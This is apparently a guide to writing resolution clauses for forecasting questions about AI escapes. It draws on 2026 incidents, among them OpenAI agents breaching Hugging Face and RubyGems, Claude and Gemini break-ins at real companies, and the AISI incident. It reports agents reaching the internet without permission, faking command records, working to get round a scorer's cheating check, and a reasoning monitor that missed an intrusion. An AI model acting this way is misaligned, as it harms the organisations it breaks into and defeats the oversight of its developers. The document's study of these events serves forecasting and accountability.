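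Some questions combine news with official sources. For Portugal's presidential election, Polymarket used credible reporting first and the national election commission's results if there was "ambiguity". That order is reasonable for an election, where an official count will settle any doubt, but nobody publishes an official count of AI escapes. The Polymarket question *AI bubble burst* (2025) reverses the order by making official company information the primary source, though credible reporting "will also be used". It has no rule for conflicts between the two.

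If a question doesn't rank its sources, voters may resolve it by the platform's precedents. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that when a question trades near 99.8%, voters may resolve it early on credible reporting, even without formal confirmation. But bettors read the same headlines as everyone else, so a price near certainty doesn't show that anyone has checked the test conditions. The guide puts a question's written criteria ahead of these precedents, so an author has good reason to include a source hierarchy.

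Manifold's question on restricted systems accepts major news coverage of official findings. The Axios and Next Web stories about AISI show the weakness of this wording, because both covered official findings but only one headline used the word "escaped". The resolver should read the finding itself if it is public, and count coverage only when it is not, as with testimony at a closed hearing.

Manifold's $100 million loss-of-control question has a longer list of sources, which includes official incident databases (such as the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker), regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and credible reporting from major outlets. The list doesn't rank these sources or include a rule for conflicts between them. If a company's financial filing put its losses at $80 million and a newspaper estimated $120 million, both sources would be acceptable,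 but the question would resolve differently depending on which was used. For damage, a filing should usually come first, because technical reports rarely include costs and a company can face penalties for misstating its losses. The databases should not count as separate evidence, since they usually compile what others have published.

Resolvers should also open the original article. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is feeding users fabricated information* found invented news stories in timelines on Polymarket. The magazine sent the Associated Press 353 links from the site that looked like AP articles, and a spokesperson confirmed that none was authentic.

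### When news should be enough

A hierarchy that accepted only technical reports would fail whenever nobody published one. The Tradesports missile contract failed in a similar way when its only named source declined to comment. News should therefore be enough to establish a particular fact if no primary source addresses it and the reporting is based on documents or named witnesses.

The discovery of Modal's part in the breach meets this standard. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, credits Reuters with first naming the company, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had done. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, then confirmed on the record that the agents had used a customer's open endpoint. He told Axios the same (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions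 about Modal and pointed to its public statement. A resolver could have relied on Bubna's confirmation at that point, and OpenAI's technical report later supported his account.

Reporting from unnamed sources is harder to use. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the escape attempt began around July 9 and that the agents were inside Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. OpenAI's report later gave the same dates for the intrusion and July 8 for the first internet access, but a resolver in July had no way to check the sources' account. Still, excluding all anonymous sources could mean missing a hidden escape, because an employee who reveals one may have good reason to stay anonymous. A fair compromise is to accept an anonymous leak only when the outlet has obtained documents and describes what they contain.

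A refusal to comment should not count as a denial. If the developer specifically disputes the facts, its denial is a primary source, and the resolver should weigh it under the conflict rule.

### A sample source hierarchy

> The resolver decides what happened from primary sources, meaning documents by the developer, the tester, the owner of an affected system, or an investigator or official body that examined the original records. Full reports prevail over first statements. Whether the facts count depends on this question's definitions, not on a source's use of words such as "escape," "breach" or "misaligned." If primary sources conflict on a fact, the source with the most direct access to the relevant records prevails, and an outside investigator who examined the same records prevails over the developer. If this does not settle the conflict, the resolver treats the fact as unknown. The latest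 version published before resolution prevails, including any later document by the same body, but the resolver ignores changes that the publisher has disowned. If no primary source addresses a fact, the resolver may use original reporting based on documents that the outlet describes or on a named witness with direct knowledge. Incident database entries, AI-generated summaries and stories that repeat such reporting add no further evidence. The resolver treats a body's failure to comment as neither a confirmation nor a denial.

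The clause also needs a rule for unknown facts, such as counting an event by default unless the evidence shows that every affected system was part of the test. To apply the clause, the resolver has to read more than headlines. The two main reports on the Hugging Face breach run to 128 pages, far more than anyone can read in the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus allows for most questions. A question writer can reduce the work by asking forecasters who dispute an outcome to cite the passage they rely on, so that the resolver has to check only a few paragraphs.

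## Requiring confirmation by the developer or an independent body

A source hierarchy helps a resolver choose between conflicting accounts, but sometimes there is only one. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Nobody outside the company had confirmed this, and nobody knew whose model it was. A confirmation requirement settles whether a question should resolve YES on such a report alone or wait until someone else supports it.

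An author can choose from five main rules. In the table, an independent body is a tester, investigator or government agency that the developer does not control. Confirmation by the victim, meaning the owner of an affected system, counts only under the any-two rule.

| Who must confirm | False alarms it stops | Genuine events it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer only | Outsiders' mistakes about whose model it was, or whether an AI was involved | Events that the developer misses, hides or cannot observe |
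| An independent body only | Mistaken or exaggerated admissions by the developer | Events that no outsider gets to investigate |
| Either | Rumors, and claims that only a victim makes | Events that the developer does not admit and no outsider gets to investigate |
| Both | Nearly all | Every event that the developer does not admit or no outsider investigates |
| Any two of developer, victim, tester and investigator | Errors and exaggerations by a single body | Events that only one body knows about or will discuss |

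None of these rules can replace an exclusion for tests. Anthropic reported the blackmail test, so it would satisfy a developer-only rule. The test is excluded only because the event definition requires a real system.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Hugging Face found its intruder with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. In its first statement, Hugging Face wrote that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

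That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, but it missed another batch that also had access. Anthropic found that batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained the fourth incident, which was by then about seven months old. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

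That is fairly reassuring, but the reviewer was a model from the same family as the models it reviewed. Anthropic also tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

Outsiders had seen one part of the Claude break-ins. PyPI quarantined Mythos 5's malicious package within 18 minutes, according to *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026). Hakan checked PyPI's public logs after a member of an online group had used Anthropic's announcement to work out which package it was. But the logs show only that an account called skydev-mirror-7719 uploaded it, and Hakan acknowledges that such checks help only someone who already has an idea of what to look for.

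AISI ran the tests in the incident named after it and was the first to report the incident, on August 4. Both developers acknowledged it that month. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5's behavior followed in October, as Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

Another attack, outside the set of seven, went unexplained for months. On May 12, somebody flooded RubyGems, the public library for the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages, and its maintainers stopped accepting new accounts. In September, three outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, summarizes their evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the packages used similar tricks to collect the same sort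 of files as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged in another incident.

The researchers reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems. Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its logs or found it and kept quiet. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that the tasks were benign. A day later, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company was looking into the researchers' findings.

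The table shows when five of the seven test cases met each rule. It leaves out the two arranged tests, where nobody disputes what happened. "Not yet" means no qualifying statement seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

| Case | Developer only | Independent only | Either | Both | Any two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GitHub post | July 20 | Not yet | July 20 | Not yet | Not yet |
| The Hugging Face breach | July 21 | August 26 | July 21 | August 26 | July 21 |
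| The Claude break-ins | July 30; September for the fourth | Not yet | July 30; September for the fourth | Not yet | Not yet, though arguable for the PyPI attack |
| The AISI incident | August | August 4 | August 4 | August | August |
| The ROME tunnel | 2025 | Not yet | 2025 | Not yet | Not yet |

Requiring confirmation from both the developer and an independent body would have excluded three of the five cases so far, while accepting either would have included all five, on the earliest date available. The RubyGems attack would cause a dispute under any of the rules, because OpenAI admitted little in its reply and the researchers worked from public traces.

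None of these admissions has turned out to be false, so the year's record gives little support for a stricter rule. OpenAI's came closest to being doubtful. In July the security site OpenSourceMalware described the security community as skeptical that OpenAI's model was behind the Hugging Face breach, and a company could have a motive to exaggerate what its models can do. But stolen credentials tied OpenAI's agents to the breach, and Wijk and colleagues traced the attack through the agents' transcripts. Admitting to a break-in also invites lawsuits and official investigations, so a developer has more to lose than to gain by inventing one.

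### Why a developer-only rule measures disclosure

Suppose one forecaster thinks an escape by 2028 has a 40% chance, and that the developer would have a 25% chance of announcing it if it happened. Another thinks an escape has only a 10% chance, but that the developer would certainly announce it. If only the developer's confirmation counts, both should answer 10%, even though their estimates of an escape differ by a factor of four. Readers could not work out the probability of an escape from a forecast that gives only the probability of an announced one.

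Such a forecast can also rise when no model has changed. The Claude break-ins took place between January and July, but Anthropic announced none of them until another company's disclosure led it to look for them. Under a developer-only rule, a question resolves YES for a developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds, and NO for one that never checks. A reader who used these questions to compare companies could easily conclude that the careless one was safer.

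A question about disclosure is fine if its title makes that plain. Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* is about whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will publish an official statement that an AI agent ran an expensive training run by itself. The notes under the question include the caveat that companies "might avoid publicizing" this. Because the title includes the word "states", forecasters know to allow for a company's silence, which they wouldn't know from a title like "Will an AI system escape by 2028?"

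The rule's weakness is that a developer may not disclose an escape, and often no law requires it to. Alibaba's team chose to describe the ROME tunnel in a technical report; otherwise, probably nobody outside the team would have known about it.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers may have nothing to disclose. For example, when Hugging Face responded to the breach, commercial models refused to analyze the attack data, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and none of the data left its systems. GLM-5.2's developer would have had no record of that work. It also would have had no record if someone had run the model on a private server and it had broken into a stranger's network.

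For models with published weights, the question's author should accept confirmation from whoever was running the system. That person may be a hobbyist who doesn't notice the escape or a criminal who won't come forward, in which case the only remaining evidence is on the victim's computers. The wording may also need to change from "escape its developer's control" to "escape the control of whoever is running it", because a developer gives up most of its control over a model by publishing the weights.

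### What the METR and Redwood Research review covered

After the breach, OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, and that work led to the report by Wijk and colleagues. If a resolution clause doesn't define "independent body", it is unclear whether CrowdStrike would qualify.

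METR took no payment for the work, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI controlled the researchers' access. It first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice, giving them more data each time. They could request records but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

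The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier episodes in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behavior.

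Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they didn't simply submit the flags. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to get around that check, although OpenAI had never switched such a check on. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but as far as the researchers could tell, these were all small trials.

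The researchers acknowledge that they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That was still far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also write that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

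Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The Institute for Security and Technology had noted in advance that METR's review would not be a root-cause investigation. METR itself wants outsiders to lead or review such investigations, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

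A resolver needs less information than these critics do. It can settle most escape questions by knowing which models acted, on what instructions and against whom, and the seven questions cover that. But it would still depend largely on OpenAI to learn whether the sandbox's controls were working, and entirely on OpenAI for information about the July 19 takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. With any review, it is useful to check whether anyone asked the investigators about the disputed fact.

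### METR's investigation of Anthropic

By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four Claude incidents, on terms that look more generous than OpenAI's. The initial period is eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December, so the Claude break-ins still do not meet any rule that requires confirmation by an independent body.

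METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, under varying conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted.

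Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's standard that an evaluator should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time and because the two are socially close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

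That is a serious objection to relying on METR to clear a company, but it matters much less for confirming an escape. An investigator who is friendly with a developer, or afraid of losing access to it, would be tempted to play an incident down, so a report of an escape from that investigator is more believable. The same investigator's failure to find an escape is weak evidence that there wasn't one. A resolver should be warier of an investigator who gains from a YES, such as a rival company or someone who has bet on the question.

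Requiring independent confirmation also does little when a company stays silent. METR and Redwood Research gained access to OpenAI after it had admitted the breach, and METR's agreement with Anthropic likewise followed an announcement. Investigators who need a company's permission can rarely expose what it is hiding. The exceptions in 2026 were AISI, which had run the tests itself and held the records, and the RubyGems researchers, who could read the public packages without permission. METR's request for transcripts did help, however, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing them.

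### Three questions that depend on confirmation

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights...* is a developer-only question with a deadline at the end of 2026. It resolves YES if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack and "believes" that somebody stole the weights of a proprietary model. "Believes" is a sensible threshold, because a company may never be certain what an intruder copied. The list of four companies is more of a problem, because it excludes a theft from xAI or DeepSeek. A theft that the FBI announced while the company declined to comment would not count either.

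One trader bet on NO when the question stood at about 54%, estimating the probability at about 25%, partly because companies "have every incentive to downplay or not disclose breaches". The trader read the rules correctly, and anybody who quoted the 54% as the chance of a theft misread them. The wording also leaves open whether a company "suffered a cyberattack" if its own model copied the weights out.

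*Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic...*, the first entry in a bank of AI questions, is about whether a model will deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. Confirmation can come from either one of five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI) or one of four auditors (METR, Apollo Research, the UK's AISI and the US AI Safety Institute). The source must explicitly state that the model did worse than it could have and did so intentionally or strategically. This defines "confirm" well because it lists the facts a statement must contain, although intent will be hard for anyone to establish.

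An escape question that borrowed the list would miss the ROME tunnel, since Alibaba isn't on it. It also wouldn't count a report from a victim such as Hugging Face, or from Redwood Research alone. It is safer to describe the kind of body that qualifies and give the names as examples. The original question also accepts "credible private confirmation" if it is unambiguous. This would allow some events to count that a company will discuss only in confidence, but forecasters couldn't check the outcome. A resolver who relies on a private statement should at least publish who made it and what it confirmed.

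Metaculus question 45467 is whether it will "be confirmed before 2027" that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach took any OpenAI model weights. The title doesn't specify who has to confirm it. That matters more than usual here because the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine the takeover of OpenAI's systems. An independent-only rule would therefore make a YES almost impossible before the deadline. Under an any-two rule, OpenAI would be both the developer and the victim, so a company with two roles should count once. The forecasters' 7% must combine doubt about the theft with doubt that anybody would confirm it in time, and there is no way to separate the two.

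### A sample confirmation clause

The clause below starts from the either rule and adds a route for silent developers and open-weight models.

> An event is confirmed when one of the following states, under its own name, that the acts this question requires took place: (a) the developer of the AI system, or whoever was running it; (b) an independent body that examined the system's transcripts or logs; or (c) the owner of an affected system together with an independent investigator who examined that owner's records. The confirming party need not call the acts an escape or accept blame. "We believe" and "very likely" are enough, but "may have" and "cannot rule out" are not. A partial admission confirms only the facts it contains, and another qualifying party may confirm the rest. A refusal to comment, a failure to reply or the announcement of an investigation is neither a confirmation nor a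 denial. An internal document counts as its author's statement if a news outlet has obtained it and describes its contents. A body is independent if the developer does not control it, it does not compete with the developer, and it has no stake in this question's outcome. It must disclose who paid for its work, what access it had, what it was asked to examine, and whether anyone removed important findings. A report that does not mention an event is evidence against it only if the investigators were asked to look for it.

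Under this clause, the RubyGems attack was still unconfirmed in mid-September. OpenAI's remark about benign tasks describes what the agents were asked to do. It is at most an admission that the agents were OpenAI's, and it doesn't establish whether they tried to steal keys. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's logs, so they could not confirm the attack on their own. If RubyGems examined its own records with the researchers and reached the same conclusion, the attack would count, whatever OpenAI said.

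## Setting the event window, the disclosure deadline and the waiting period

The RubyGems attack happened in May 2026, but outside researchers did not link it to OpenAI's agents until September. If a question had covered only the first half of the year, its resolver would have needed to know whether evidence from September counted. The wording "by June 30, 2026" would leave this unclear, because June 30 could be the last day for the attack, the last day for news of it, or the day the resolver decides.

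A clause should set the event window, the disclosure deadline and the waiting period separately. The dates entered on a forecasting site don't replace them. On Metaculus, forecasting stops on the close date, and the resolution date is "often just a guess", according to the site's guidelines. Under the same guidelines, authors should state the period a question covers in the question's text.

The waiting period is easy to set when the answer will be published on a schedule. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a question on US unemployment in June 2024. The site would stop taking forecasts at the end of June and wait for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish the figure in July. Nobody reports AI escapes on a schedule, so the question writer has to estimate how long the news will take to come out.

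### How long disclosure took in 2026

| Event | When it happened | First public report | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | July 11 to 13 | July 16 | 3 days after it ended | OpenAI took responsibility on day 5; its technical report came on day 41 |
| The AISI incident | July 25 to 28 | August 4 | 7 days after it ended | OpenAI gave its account on day 1 |
| OpenAI agents' use of strangers' Hugging Face tokens | May 26 | August 26 at the latest | About 3 months | |
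| The earliest Claude break-ins in Anthropic's first report | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic revised its diagnosis on day 41 |
| Gemini's break-ins at three companies | May | September 18 | About 4 months | |
| The RubyGems attack | May 12 | September | About 4 months | OpenAI said it was investigating |
| OpenAI agents' edits to Wikipedia's practice pages | From May 12 | Early October | Nearly 5 months | |
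| The Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | September 9 | About 8 months | |

Hugging Face could report its breach within days because it had caught the intruder itself. Disclosure took months when the victims noticed nothing, and in the Claude break-ins, most of that time passed before Anthropic knew either. Anthropic found the April incidents on July 24, notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

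Google's delay had a different cause. The company knew that its Gemini model had broken into three companies but chose not to announce it. The break-ins happened in another of Irregular's exercises, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes the newspaper's account of Google's reasons: the model had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

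Typical delays are probably longer than these, because the table can include only events that had come to light by December.

### A question that closed on June 30, 2026

Suppose a site had opened this question on January 1, 2026: "Will an AI system break into a real company's computers, without a person directing the attack, by June 30, 2026?" On June 30 the resolver searches, finds no such event and resolves the question NO, even though Claude models had entered real systems in January and April and Gemini had done so in May. The Claude break-ins count because the question doesn't require the AI to cross a barrier.

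The resolver in this example made no mistake, so forecasters can't count on the wrong answer being corrected unless the question provides for it. By default, Good Judgment Open uses only the evidence available when a question's open period ends, so it would also have resolved the question NO. Metaculus can change a resolution that was wrong "given the information available at the time", but the information available on June 30 supported NO. Manifold's guidance for moderators allows a later change if events alter the answer, but generally leaves that decision to the question's creator.

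A later disclosure deadline would have helped, but how much later it needed to be depends on when the event window ended. Each window below starts on January 1, 2026.

| End of event window | Deadline the same day | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | NO | NO | NO | YES, from September 9 |
| April 30 | NO | YES, on the last day | YES | YES |
| June 30 | NO | YES, from July 30 | YES | YES |

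Three extra months would have been enough for the June question, because by September 30 Anthropic had disclosed all four of its incidents and Google had confirmed its three. Extending the deadline to six months would not have changed the answer, though it might have for a question about the number of incidents.

The three-month deadline worked partly by luck, since Anthropic might not have searched its records in July without OpenAI's announcement. For the window ending in April, Anthropic's report arrived on the last day allowed. For the window ending in January, a six-month deadline would have been too short. Twelve months is therefore safer, although we can't tell from one year's incidents how many events would still be undisclosed by then.

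### Events at the edges of the window

In the comments on Manifold's $100 million question, a trader asked whether incidents from 2026 would count if they happened before the question opened. The trader had no specific event in mind and was "just wondering in case one is uncovered later". The answer was that any incident in 2026 counts.

That settles the start of the window, but nobody asked about the end, where a hidden incident causes more trouble. Manifold's rules end the window and the disclosure period on the same day, so an incident in early January had almost a year to be disclosed, while one in December has at most 31 days. The documentation must also support a figure for the damage, which victims may need months to calculate. The Manifold question on restricted systems also uses one date for both, but this matters less because its window runs until the end of 2045 and only incidents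 in the last few months are affected.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights*, by contrast, counts only a cyberattack that takes place after the question's creation. Another Manifold question, on serious damage to a major company by an AI agent, limits the evidence to what people post in the comments before the market closes. That saves the resolver from searching, but a widely reported incident could fail to count because nobody posted a link.

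Sites also differ on whether to count events that happened before a question was asked. Good Judgment Open normally excludes them. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, without knowing that Facebook already had, and the question resolved as ambiguous. Someone writing an escape question is especially likely to make this mistake. Anyone who asked in February 2026 about the "first" break-in by an AI system would not have known that Claude Opus 4.6 had already carried one out. Escape questions are better with a start date for the window and without the word "first".

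An escape can also take several days. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8 and first extracted files from Hugging Face's servers on July 11, so a window ending on July 10 would include only the first act. The clause should date an event by the last act the question requires. It should also name a time zone. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time by default and Good Judgment Open uses Pacific Time, so an event at 5 p.m. on December 31 in California falls in the next year on Metaculus.

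Developers often publish only the month of an incident, as Anthropic and Google did. Event windows that end on the last day of a month avoid most of the resulting disputes. If a question asks for a date, Metaculus uses the midpoint of the period by default.

### Waiting 7, 45 or 90 days

The waiting period begins when the first qualifying report appears. The table shows what a resolver would have learned by the end of each waiting period.

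| First report | 7 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach, July 16 | Whose agents they were | How they got out, the correction about Modal, and both main reports | Nothing more that affects a YES |
| The Claude break-ins, July 30 | A correction to the name of OpenAI's evaluation | The revised diagnosis and the fourth incident | Nothing from METR |
| The AISI incident, August 4 | OpenAI's account of the test | Anthropic's acknowledgment | Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5's behavior |

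A seven-day waiting period would have prevented the most serious possible mistake, resolving on the Hugging Face breach before anyone knew whose model was involved. But OpenAI didn't name Artifactory as the agents' escape route until July 28, day 12, so a resolver applying the barrier requirement after a week would have known only that the agents had exploited unnamed software.

A 45-day wait would have included the main reports on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. Both coincidentally arrived on day 41, with only four days to spare. The clause can allow for slower investigations by letting the resolver extend the wait once if a primary source disputes a fact that would decide the outcome.

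Waiting 90 days would have added little. Anthropic's October assessment of Mythos 5 concerned the model's reasoning, which a well-written definition doesn't depend on. If the first eight weeks of METR's investigation began on September 9, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4, a week after the 90 days would have ended.

Questions that ask when something will happen need a longer waiting period. Metaculus question 34397 asks when an AI will gain unauthorized access to outside systems. If the Claude break-ins count, the answer moved to an earlier date twice as evidence appeared. On July 21 the earliest known case was probably the July breach, on July 30 it was an incident in April, and on September 9 it was one in January. A resolver who waited 45 days from July 21 would have settled on April instead of January.

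Some questions avoid waiting by making the first publication final. Good Judgment Open does this by default for statistics that agencies later revise. That is reasonable for an unemployment figure, since the first release is a well-defined number, but the first report of an escape may omit the facts the question depends on. Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, reproduces the rules for a question on whether ChatGPT would have an outage by February 28, 2026. Under those rules, OpenAI's first classification of an incident counts even if OpenAI later downgrades it, but a later upgrade to an outage also counts if it comes within the question's timeframe. In an escape question, such a rule would let a false alarm count as an escape even after it was corrected.

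### What waiting costs

With a 12-month disclosure deadline, a question about 2027 can't finally resolve NO until the end of 2028. Forecasters get their scores a year later, and bettors can't use their money until then. If a bettor could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a NO share that will pay $1 in a year is worth about 95 cents today, even to someone certain of the outcome. Unless the site pays interest, the market price may correspond to a 5% chance of an escape even when every trader is sure there wasn't one.

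The delay also means that an official planning containment rules in early 2028 could read the forecasts but would not yet know which forecasters had been right about 2027. An author can shorten the delay by asking about each quarter separately. The question on the first quarter of 2027 would then be final by the end of March 2028, nine months before a question on the whole year.

When an event is reported late, Good Judgment Open closes the question retroactively, as of the day before the event, and ignores later forecasts. This ties scores to events rather than to news coverage, but it gives forecasters a bad incentive when events stay hidden. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that an undisclosed break-in has already happened and, if it hasn't, a 10% chance of one in the rest of the window. If every break-in is eventually disclosed, the chance of YES is 37% (30% plus a tenth of the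 remaining 70%). But today's forecast will count only if no break-in has happened yet, so the forecaster scores best by answering 10%. For this reason, Metaculus allows retroactive closing only when the outcome doesn't depend on the timing, as with the success of a rocket launch whose date is unknown. For an escape question, forecasting should stop no earlier than the first public report.

### Provisional resolution and different waits for YES and NO

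A provisional resolution gives forecasters an early result without making it final. Metaculus lets a question resolve on initial results and re-resolve if the final results differ, and suggests this for elections. In the June 30 example, the resolver would have posted a provisional NO on June 30 and withdrawn it on July 30, when Anthropic published its report. After a 45-day wait, the question would have resolved YES on September 13.

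A provisional NO works best where only scores are at stake. A betting site that pays out on one may be unable to recover the money, so it should post the result but hold the payments. "No qualifying event disclosed so far" is more accurate wording than a provisional "NO", which people may quote as proof that nothing happened.

A question should resolve YES only after the developer or an investigator has had time to check whether the evidence is mistaken. In 2026 a few weeks were usually enough, so 45 days after the first report is a reasonable wait. The question should not resolve NO before the disclosure deadline, because evidence of an escape may take most of a year to appear.

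The drawback is that YES resolutions arrive first. If a site asks ten such questions and two resolve YES within months, anyone who checks before the deadline will see only YES resolutions. Forecasters who always give high probabilities will look better than they are. A site should compare forecasters only after the disclosure deadline has passed for every question in the group.

### Why reporting laws don't set a disclosure deadline

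An author can't rely on the law for a shorter deadline, because the legal deadlines apply to developers' reports to the government, which are not public. California requires these reports within 15 days, and New York will require them within 72 hours. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, also has a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the developer only has to tell an appropriate authority.

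The periods also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15-day period runs from discovery, so even if the law had covered the January break-in, the period would have started about seven months after the event.

A disclosure deadline should be a calendar date, so that it doesn't depend on who knew what inside a company. It can be hard to say when a company discovered something. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed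 signals.

California also lets a developer amend its report if it learns more, which is a sensible precedent for treating a first account as provisional.

### Sample wording for the dates

This version is for a question about 2027.

> The event must take place between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC), whether or not this question was open at the time. An event takes place when the AI system completes the last act this question requires. If the sources give only a month, that whole month must fall within these dates. The first public report of the event must appear in a source this question accepts by December 31, 2028 (the disclosure deadline). The resolver waits 45 days after that report, then resolves YES if the evidence meets this question's definition and confirmation requirement. Confirmation may arrive at any point in those 45 days, even after the disclosure deadline. If confirmation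 is still missing after 45 days, the resolver keeps the question unresolved until it arrives or the disclosure deadline passes. The resolver may extend the wait once, by up to 45 days, if a primary source disputes a fact that would decide the outcome. If no qualifying event is public by January 1, 2028, the resolver posts "No qualifying event disclosed so far" as a provisional NO, which does not release payments. NO becomes final once the disclosure deadline and any wait still running have ended. Evidence that first appears after that does not change the outcome.

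## Calculating what stricter requirements cost in missed events

A real escape resolves a question YES only if it falls outside the exclusion, appears in a source the question accepts, gets the required confirmation and comes to light before the disclosure deadline. Some real events fail each requirement, and the losses multiply. If nine in ten events meet each of four requirements, only about two in three may meet all of them. A question writer can work out what this does to the forecast with one formula:

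> P(YES) = P(event) × P(all requirements met | event) + P(no event) × P(false alarm | no event)

The vertical bar means "given". The first product is the chance that a real event happens and meets the requirements, and the second is the chance of a false alarm.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for errors in medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated HIV rate to 2.4%.

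### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an escape has a 30% chance of happening during the event window. Under a strict clause, 80% of real escapes fall outside the exclusion. Of those, 90% appear in an accepted source, 70% of those are confirmed, and 80% of the confirmed escapes become known before the deadline. Multiplying these four percentages shows that about 40% of real escapes would resolve the question YES. If no escape happens, the question still has a 2% chance of resolving YES by mistake. Under a loose clause, 95% of real escapes resolve the question YES, but the chance of a mistaken YES rises to 15%.

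The strict question should then have a 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 13%, chance of resolving yes, and the loose one 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 39%. Both differ from the 30% probability of the event itself, which is what most readers want to know.

| | Strict clause | Loose clause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real event resolves YES | 40% | 95% |
| Chance of a YES if there is no event | 2% | 15% |
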